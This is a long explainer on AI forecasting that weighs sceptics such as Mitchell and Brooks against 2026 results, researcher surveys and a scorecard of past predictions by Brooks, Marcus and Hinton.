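Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) to help explain why AI keeps going through cycles of confidence and disappointment. The most important is the belief that success on a narrow task is a small step along a single path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the same criticism decades before, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to treating the first monkey that climbed a tree as progress towards a moon landing. Climbing taller trees would never get the monkey to the moon, because that takes a rocket, which is a completely different technology. In Mitchell's view, the narrow programs lacked common sense.

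This description fits the programs she had in mind very well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, and its methods contributed little to later work on language. The description fits the models of 2026 less well. One model can write software, work on open problems in mathematics and paint a recognisable bridge with a robot arm it was never designed for. Patel calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence too, because it is still worse than people at most jobs, but he points out that it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did. Its skills would not have improved together if they had nothing in common.

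AI capabilities have not all improved equally. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. The exponential trend continued on tasks with answers a computer could check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, and that researchers needed to do much more work of this kind.

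Models may do poorly on judgement today because it is a separate ability, which would fit Mitchell's argument, or because it is a few years behind, since models were also poor at arithmetic in 2023. The long trend in METR's data comes from tasks with clear answers, so it will take several more rounds of the new tests to tell which explanation is right. For now, Mitchell's claim looks wrong about breadth but may still be right about judgement.

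Another fallacy she identifies concerns names. In the 1970s, Drew McDermott, who later warned of an AI winter, complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "understand" and then believed the names were accurate. He called these names wishful mnemonics. OpenAI's "research intern" might be a modern example. The company defines the term clearly, but a reader who sees only the headline will imagine a human intern, who also asks why the project is worth doing and may be running it a few years later.

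### The steam-engine argument

Rodney Brooks made the most general argument on 8 November 2026, after most of the year's famous results. His *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* compares neural networks and reinforcement learning to steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines on a large scale in 1712. The separate condenser, which made them efficient enough to drive factories, came 57 years later. Locomotives and river boats followed, then steamships that could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still make a profit. The turbine came in 1884 and made it possible to generate electricity in one place and use it in another.

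Brooks estimates that steam stopped driving new inventions around 1900. An observer in 1890 might have expected it to power whatever came next, since it had succeeded for almost two centuries. But petrol engines replaced it in cars, and it was never the right technology for aeroplanes or rockets. Steam turbines still produce much of the world's electricity, and Brooks expects fusion power stations to use them too.

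Brooks concludes that a winning technology will eventually meet problems it can't solve, so nobody should bet that today's machine learning will solve every problem in AI. He also concludes that researchers should already be working on machine learning's successors, since new technologies take decades of sustained effort to become practical.

This is sound advice about how to divide a research budget, but it is an incomplete reason to think that human-level AI is far away. Brooks says that nobody knows when current techniques will reach their limits or how far they can go. They might stall before human level, or they might reach it in 2030 and be replaced by something better in 2050. Steam transformed manufacturing, farming and trade before it reached its limits. To show that current techniques will fall short, Brooks needs a reason to think that human-level AI is beyond them, as the aeroplane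 was beyond the steam engine. His argument about touch provides one for manual work, but the steam engine analogy doesn't provide one for mathematics or law.

No result could refute the first lesson, because a technology that has not failed yet may always fail later. The second lesson is easier to challenge. Brooks counts 80 years of work behind today's learning methods, but human researchers did nearly all of it. If AI systems take over a large part of AI research, a successor to those methods might not take decades. Several people changed their minds in 2026 because they think this shift has begun.

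### The results of 2026

AI improved faster at mathematics than at anything else. Patel recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. A year later, it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026, models were solving some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although sceptics could say that nobody had tried very hard to solve those problems or that something close to the solution was already in print.

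The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations that describe how fluids flow always give sensible answers. OpenAI's system took 88 hours to show that they don't. Live Science reported in September, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents took part. That comes to about a century of work for a single agent. In their proof, according to the same report, the fluid's speed becomes infinite under a smooth outside force. Live Science also reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

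A large team of agents can also make up for the unreliability of each one. If one attempt at a difficult step had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, 10,000 independent attempts would include at least one success more than 99.99% of the time, and a proof checker would find it. Real attempts are not fully independent, because copies of the same model tend to fail in the same ways. Even so, an agent too unreliable to book a holiday unsupervised can be extremely productive when its mistakes waste only computing time.

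The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, thinks that AI has begun to automate proof, but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts the distinction but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability. Ord's point matters if the aim is to understand mathematics, but less for predicting how AI could affect the many jobs in which somebody else sets the problem.

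In programming, a huge change in output can produce a much smaller change in results. In October, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported that Anthropic had disclosed this figure in a securities filing. In the same filing, Anthropic said each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

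METR spent 11 weeks examining how this had affected Anthropic's progress. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. The public can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

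The gap between 45 times as much code and twice the progress is large, even allowing for the different starting dates. Some of the extra code is surely less valuable than what engineers used to write by hand, and researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. But doubling the pace of progress at a leading AI company would be remarkable, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

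### People who changed their minds

George Hotz, an engineer who founded the machine learning project tinygrad and blogs as geohot, held a version of the first sceptical claim a few model generations ago. He expected progress from current techniques to level off, reasoning that models learn from mediocre data and so would end up mediocre. In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (30 November 2026), he called that view "dumb".

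Hotz changed his mind because of work he could judge himself. He gave several models the first assignment from a university course on compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Only GPT-6.2 Astra passed every hidden test, and its code was about a third as long as the other models'. Google's Gemini Neon outperformed him in one of his specialities, writing kernels, the small programs that make graphics chips run fast. These are a few informal tests by one person, all in programming, but they carry some weight because a polished demonstration is unlikely to fool an expert in his own field. Hotz also thinks models can still improve a lot, since a human brain learns from so much less data.

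Patel is a podcaster, not a practitioner, but he changed his mind further and explained why in more detail. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's argument starts from the fact that AI advances fastest where it can check its own work, and AI research offers many such checks. For example, a researcher who changes how a model trains can immediately measure how well it predicts text it has not seen. Laboratories also care less than mathematicians about why something works, so they would gain more from trying thousands of ideas and keeping the best. Many past advances combined ideas that were already available. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that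 people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Patel thinks that if AI took over such work, it could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting systems would be generally capable, even if the AIs that built them were narrow.

This directly answers Mitchell, who denied that narrow success leads to general intelligence. Patel proposes one narrow skill, AI research, that might lead to it. A reader, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part of building AGI is turning a vague goal into something measurable that a model can't game. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, and that a better learning method usually helps across many of them. He also paid for a study of what had improved the first stage of training between 2019 and 2026. Better data accounted for more of the improvement than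 better model designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and adding model-generated text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

Wu's objection is stronger than Patel acknowledges. METR asked models to design new ways of measuring AI, which is close to the task Wu described, and its staff found none of the results useful. An AI that does research and can improve any score it is given, but can't tell which scores are worth improving, would still need people to direct it.

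The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli first published an explanation of METR's study that largely endorsed its findings, but was much less comfortable with them two weeks after the study came out. Tadepalli argues that the study provides evidence about automating AI research but none about whether that would lead to AI that beats experts in other fields. People who expect human-level AI to take a long time mostly doubt the second step, because those fields need data that a laboratory can't generate for itself.

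Tadepalli also thinks AI deserves less of the credit for Anthropic's faster progress. When researchers become more productive, their company will naturally give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that this explained part of the gain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that if the true figure were even seven, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates from this that the newer AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. People are poor at answering such hypothetical questions, but they are probably no better at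 estimating their own speed.

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, is the clearest example of an expert who has seen the same results and still expects a long wait. His median date for full automation is 2040. On 27 November he told Patel that his main disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed stock of computer chips and roughly fixed data from the outside world, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years, because he thinks the evidence so far is too weak to justify a higher estimate.

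Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027 or soon afterwards, thinks the automated researchers would then fairly quickly fix faults such as the need for enormous amounts of data. He sees a missing ability as one more research problem for them to solve. Erdil doubts they could solve it without many more chips and much more data, which would have to come from factories, hospitals, offices and other places where progress takes longer than a training run.

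## How many AI researchers are sceptical?

Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo drew different conclusions from the same results. Surveys give a rough idea of how common each view is. In a survey published in early 2025, most of the AI researchers who answered a question about current methods doubted that those methods would lead to human-level AI. In 2023, the average forecast of a much larger group was a 50% chance that human-level AI would be possible by 2047. Both results depend heavily on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

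### Doubts about current methods

The most quoted figure comes from the survey for the AAAI's 2025 panel report. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up large language models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. But the AAAI asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", which covers more than language models. The 76% is also probably not a share of all 475 researchers, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about.

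About 55% of the survey's respondents chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, which includes robotics. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on public perception, records that 36% chose that theme. Of those, 79% said that perceptions of AI's capabilities do not match reality. That is about 135 people, although Live Science reported it as 79% of all respondents. If between 31% and 55% of the sample also answered the question about AGI, the well-known 76% represents between about 110 and 200 people. It is not known whether those who didn't answer the question would have agreed.

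The sample was mostly academic, with 67% of respondents working or studying mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Anyone who believes that will doubt that scaling up neural networks is enough. The AAAI may also have reached fewer neural-network researchers, who are the most likely to disagree, because they have their own conference.

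In a different sample, the majority held the opposite view. Between March 2023 and February 2024, *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed people concerned with the safety of advanced AI. Many of them expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions, and only a handful thought it would take bigger breakthroughs.

The AAAI's question was about a method, so we can infer little from the answers about when respondents expect human-level AI. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail might expect someone to find the missing idea within five years. "Unlikely" is also vague, since one person may use it for a 5% chance and another for a 30% chance.

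### Dates for human-level AI

The largest survey on when researchers expect human-level AI is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, whether or not anyone adopted the technology, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

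Each respondent gave three pairs, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 sets of answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance of human-level AI in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in their 2016 survey and 2060 in the summer of 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 10% chance by 2027 shows that the average respondent was far from certain that human-level AI was distant.

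Another 774 answers concerned "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. The two dates are very hard to reconcile, because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

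Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they point out differences between the questions. People who were asked about full automation first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The instruction to assume no major disruption to science also appeared only in the question about tasks.

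Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a specialist review from the research organisation RAND, makes the same mistake when it states that the 2116 estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive by certain years, and the other half gave the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. Extending that pace forward gave a median of 19 years. Depending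 on the question and method used, the same survey can therefore give an estimate of 17, 19, 24, 34 or 93 years.

The change in forecasts between surveys is more informative than any single date, because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same. But even the 13-year shift may partly reflect the mood in 2023. Over the same period, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents expected most of those tasks to be achieved within a decade, so the dates had less room to move. They expected a few, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, to take longer.

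### Forecasts from a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts responded between 18 August and 15 September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. The expert panel's median is therefore not the view of AI researchers alone.

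The institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Sarma and colleagues add that a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after the survey closed.

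One early success does not prove that 30% was a foolish answer, since events with a 30% chance happen often. How quickly it came is stronger evidence against the forecasts. If the chance were the same every year, 30% by 2040 would mean about 2% in the first year, and even the median expert's 60% would mean only about 6%. Most of the panel evidently expected a much longer wait.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system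 existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

Multiplying the figures to account for the "if" gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, with an even chance only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but citing 2050 without the "if" makes the panel look less sceptical than it was.

The panel's definition leaves out physical work, but its date is still later than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues found for all tasks, including physical ones. The two groups were different, and the panel's definition is stricter in one way, since it requires AI to beat the best tenth of professionals. The later date therefore doesn't show that experts became more sceptical between 2023 and 2026.

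Asking experts to predict what other panellists will think can also cause confusion. An earlier question described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match. An expert who is sure that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would answer 25%, and so would an expert who thinks there is a 25% chance that everybody will. The institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented these answers.

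### Academics and company researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether AI would take over AI research, and also about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one more quickly than the last. Seven participants worked at companies with the most advanced models, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

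The company researchers mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements. The academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. But the two groups' views overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, while one company researcher expected gradual change and disliked the "all or nothing" way people discussed the subject. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself.

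The groups were so small that two or three different volunteers could have changed the result. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on related subjects or through personal contacts. The academics who accepted were probably more interested in self-improving AI than most of their colleagues, so a random sample might have shown a wider divide.

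Academic habits explain some of the scepticism. One professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said people who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues attribute this scepticism partly to decades of unfulfilled promises, which fits the caution that followed the AI winters. Researchers at the companies, by contrast, said their leaders encouraged them to discuss such scenarios.

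Company researchers also know about models that the public has not seen. OpenAI, for example, spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. That lead could explain why academics change their minds later, but not why they disagree about whether fundamental obstacles exist. A former company researcher instead emphasised that people inside the companies remembered the objections of two and four years earlier and, in the researcher's view, had watched them "turn out to be false". Academics could have learned much of that from models already on the market.

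Money is another possible reason. Stuart Russell told Live Science that AI companies had invested too much in scaling to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down". This explains what executives say in public better than what researchers say in anonymous interviews, though a large shareholding can also influence what someone sincerely believes. Academics have interests too. A company researcher told Field and colleagues that academics feared losing funding if they discussed these scenarios, and a professor without a large computing budget has reason to hope that progress doesn't depend only on scale.

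People who already expect human-level AI soon also have a strong reason to join a company trying to build it. Participants described "deep believers" leaving academia for this reason. An older survey suggests that such self-selection can matter even without a large AI company. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports answers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected in 2012 and 2013, before OpenAI existed. Attendees of an AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while the field's most cited researchers gave 2050.

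A fourth explanation is that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people are more impressed by a technology when they don't see its daily failures. Tech Brew (2025) reported that a team that surveyed AI researchers thought its results supported this idea. But if this were right, company researchers should be the most doubtful, and Field and colleagues found the opposite. The public should also expect more from AI than experts do, but in the spring 2026 panel it expected less. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, where electricity is an eight, the public's average forecast for AI in 2040 was 7.3 and the experts' was 8.1.

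Self-selection is the best supported of these explanations, because a similar difference appeared before the current companies existed. It is hard to tell how much the others add, since a typical company researcher has early access to models, a financial stake and a prior belief in the goal all at once. The four former employees had mixed views, but four people are too few to separate the causes. A better study would question researchers before they join a company and after they leave. Erdil's late date shows that working for a leading company does not determine a researcher's forecast.

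Views may also differ between countries, but the evidence is mixed. One interviewee, a professor from China, said that people there considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. In all three surveys by Grace and colleagues, however, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those who studied in North America. Both could be true, because someone can expect human-level AI fairly soon without expecting it to improve itself explosively.

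### Roboticists and the surveys of late 2026

None of these surveys reports roboticists' forecasts separately, so the impression that roboticists are especially sceptical rests on individuals such as Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg. The closest thing to a group view is the embodied AI section of the AAAI survey, which about 150 people answered. Three-quarters agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research, but respondents were not asked when AI would reach human-level physical skill. According to the accompanying chapter, there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match or exceed human performance. This is a more hopeful view than Brooks usually takes, although he served on the panel.

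The IEEE, an engineering society, surveyed technology leaders in six countries about humanoid robots. According to The Robot Report, 77% agreed with a statement that the robots' novelty could make work more fun, but that over time they would become commonplace co-workers. The respondents were not necessarily roboticists, and the statement combined two claims and gave no date.

In November 2026, Sandle reported a survey about slowing AI development. It does not measure how many researchers expect human-level AI soon, because people who expect it late can also favour a slowdown. The expert panel did give dates, but its members answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved the Riemann hypothesis.

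## How accurate have sceptics' and optimists' forecasts been?

Some of the best-known people in this debate made forecasts long enough ago to check. Among the sceptics, Rodney Brooks has kept the most thorough record of his. He has mostly been right about how slowly companies would deploy robots and driverless vehicles, and he did far better than the executives who promised self-driving cars. However, he chose a kind of prediction that is easy to get right, and he has sometimes scored himself generously.

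### Brooks's predictions of 2018

Brooks (2018) wrote in *My Dated Predictions* that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. Brooks (2020) recalled in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that the public then feared that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear, or hoped for a safe haven on Mars. He thought pundits could make such claims because nobody held them to account, so he put dates on his own predictions.

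Besides "no earlier than", he used "by" a given year for things he predicted would have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" for things he predicted would not happen before 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some predictions have both an earliest and a latest date. For example, he expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hoped they would be by 2040.

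Of the 53 dates in his 2018 tables, 36 are "no earlier than", six are "not in my lifetime", ten are "by" and one is just a year. So in about four out of five cases, he was predicting that something would not happen soon.

Brooks chose his forecast dates by asking how much of each technology was already in mass production. An electric car could use the brakes, seats and windscreen wipers that had been made for ordinary cars for a century, so he considered it easy to build. A hyperloop, which would shoot passengers through a tube in sealed capsules, needed new stations, life support and rescue procedures, so he dated it "not in my lifetime". The last hyperloop companies have since closed.

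Every New Year's Day he marks the dates that have come up as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In July 2026 Brooks also settled seven predictions early because he thought their outcomes were no longer in doubt. He scored six "no earlier than" predictions as right:

- Driverless taxis would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028.
- No major city would ban human drivers from a large area before 2027.
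- Electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027.
- No robot would help old people with several physical tasks before 2028.
- No robot in regular use would carry parcels from a van through the front door before 2028.
- Regular paid flights into orbit would not start before 2027.

The seventh, a "by" prediction, failed. He had expected tourist flights to the edge of space to run more than once a week by 2026, but Blue Origin paused its flights to work on Moon landings. Nineteen predictions are still open, and none is due before 2030.

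### Self-driving taxis

In 2017, car makers and technology companies were promising fully self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 of these predictions by executives, 18 of which had target dates of 2025 or earlier. He wrote in January 2026 that none of the 18 had come true, even late. He chose the examples himself, but he had also published his own predictions of much slower progress.

| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
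|---|---|---|
| A taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Cruise was charging for rides in San Francisco by June 2022, with remote staff helping the cars |
| Services in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, but with dedicated taxis |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026 |
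| A service in one major city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote staff |

His 2026 tables give 2021 as the first date, although he says he has not changed the original text. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in some Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, before either date, so the prediction holds only if those suburbs don't count as a major city.

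Waymo's taxis have no human driver, but Brooks counts three groups of people who help them. Customer agents answer passengers' calls. Remote staff view camera images and give the cars commands, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for small jobs like shutting a door that a passenger left open.

Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help. Brooks repeats, without giving a source, a common belief that it happens every few miles. Outsiders got some idea during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo said that its cars got past more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that some asked a person to confirm what to do. So many asked at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

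Brooks has good reason to hold the companies to their promises, especially since a taxi firm saves less if it replaces drivers with remote staff. But the test he set in a 2018 post was whether the owners of driverless taxis were "actually making money". In the same post, he described Waymo's first cars with nobody inside and quoted a tweet that called them "driverless driverless cars".

Brooks also applies the new rule inconsistently. In July he agreed to count services like Waymo's towards the 50 cities, even though they use remote staff. By the same rule, San Francisco should count as one city with a driverless taxi service. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service there "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no earlier than 2032. Waymo still chooses the exact pick-up point and sometimes drops people a little way from home, so a strict judge could keep the prediction open.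 But by his own later rule, he was about eight years too pessimistic on one of the most important questions in the table.

He also judged the 50-city prediction too early. In July he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and could not see how it would then grow fivefold in 2027. By 2 September it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. In late October Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

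Waymo would have to grow about 3.6-fold, from 14 cities to 50, by the end of 2027 to prove Brooks wrong. It nearly tripled its number of cities in the first eight months of 2026. At the same percentage growth rate, it would pass 50 around the middle of 2027, but if it kept adding the same number of cities each month, it would have only about 32 by the end of that year. Brooks has heard of no plan to reach 50, and Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents, so he will probably be right. The count will also depend on whether San Jose, which Waymo serves along with San Francisco, is treated as a separate city.

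### Misses and near misses

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks describes a mistaken forecast about Bitcoin that he nearly made. The price was about $13,000 at the end of 2017, which seemed insane to him, and he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he had no expertise in pricing cryptocurrencies, and he now tells himself to forecast only in fields he knows.

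He admits to some misses. He had expected conversational agents that keep track of long-term context to reach the market in 2025, which he now calls too optimistic because language models have no memory that updates itself. A more lenient judge might count the notes that many of them save between sessions as such a memory. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

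Brooks's predictions about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, have proved less accurate than he suggests. He expected the popular press to start reporting by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over. A handful of such articles would fulfil this prediction, even if they were wrong. In a comment under the original post, Yann LeCun objected that the general idea was "simply not going away". He compared it to the thermal engine, an idea that would have survived even if steam engines had disappeared. Brooks replied that he only meant the "hype bubble" would burst and something else would become AI's poster child. Nearly two years after his deadline, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on deep learning, and excitement about the technology grew far greater.

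Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from work researchers had already published. He scores this as correct because large language models took off in 2023 and the key paper behind them dates from June 2017. His timing was impressive, and he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But a language model is a deep neural network, as Brooks explains in the same scorecard, so it isn't beyond deep learning. LeCun's comment described what happened better.

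### Why "no earlier than" is easy to get right

In 2023 the Los Angeles Times found the majority of Brooks's predictions "spot-on", according to Slashdot. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because most ambitious products arrive later than planned. Anyone who answered "not for ten years" to every bold announcement would usually be right.

Brooks's prediction about banning human drivers shows the problem well because it has both an earliest and a latest date. He predicted that a major city would reserve a large area for driverless cars no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. No city has considered the idea, except perhaps Singapore. He therefore scores "no earlier than 2027" as right, but admits that "by 2031" is in "grave danger". The earliest date held because cities were less interested in the idea than he expected.

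Electric cars made up less than 8.5% of American car sales in 2025, so he was also right that they would not reach 30% before 2027. He now thinks even 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic", but a "no earlier than" prediction still counts as correct when its date is far too early.

In Brooks's defence, many people disagreed with him in 2018. Some took offence at his pessimism about electric cars, and one reader replied to the original post with a bet that electric cars would make up half of new American car sales by 2030. Readers who trusted Brooks over the car companies would have had much more accurate expectations, even though he never said how long the wait would be.

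It is harder to judge how sure Brooks should have been, because he gave no probabilities. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and nobody can test Brooks for this. When he wrote "no earlier than 2028", he might have given an earlier date a 40% chance or a 2% chance.

The difference matters even when every prediction is right. Suppose he had been 60% sure of each of the six "no earlier than" predictions he settled in July, and that they were independent. His chance of getting all six right would have been under 5%, so a perfect result would suggest he should have been more confident. If he had been 95% sure of each, the chance would have been about 74%, and a well-calibrated forecaster should expect that result.

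Probabilities also determine how much a miss should count. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If Brooks had given a 5% chance to a taxi service like Waymo's arriving before 2032, he would have scored 0.95², or about 0.90, when it arrived. A correct "no" at 5% scores only 0.0025, so that single miss would have added as much to his total as about 360 correct answers. At 40%, the miss would have scored 0.36.

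Brooks's newer predictions are even harder to score. *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* covers the period up to 1 January 2036 but gives no dates for particular events. Brooks expects robots to have "pathetic" dexterity, for example, but he later added that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic. He was more specific about self-driving cars in the United States, writing that "No one else matters" besides Waymo and Amazon's company Zoox. He would clearly be wrong if Tesla ran a large driverless service by 2036.

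### Marcus and Hinton

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is one of deep learning's most persistent critics. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that larger models were starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols according to rules.

Marcus did not say how anyone would measure the wall or when the field would reach it. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and systems built on deep learning have since solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The essay was badly wrong in forecasting that progress was about to stall. Marcus was closer on method, because companies did stop relying on size alone. Lean, which checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a rule-based program of the kind he wanted to combine with neural networks.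 But he expected the neural networks to contribute much less than they have.

Two months after the essay, Marcus made a forecast that is much easier to score. He offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that by the end of 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks. The tasks were following a film, answering questions reliably about a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating published proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet. Cooking still looks difficult for AI, but Marcus would probably lose, since the other four tasks need only a computer and AI has improved quickly at such work.

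Geoffrey Hinton was too optimistic about AI in radiology. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Within five years, programs did match or beat specialists in some studies of single tasks, such as reading mammograms. But radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hospitals kept hiring them, and the field was short of staff. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

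### Musk and the database of promises

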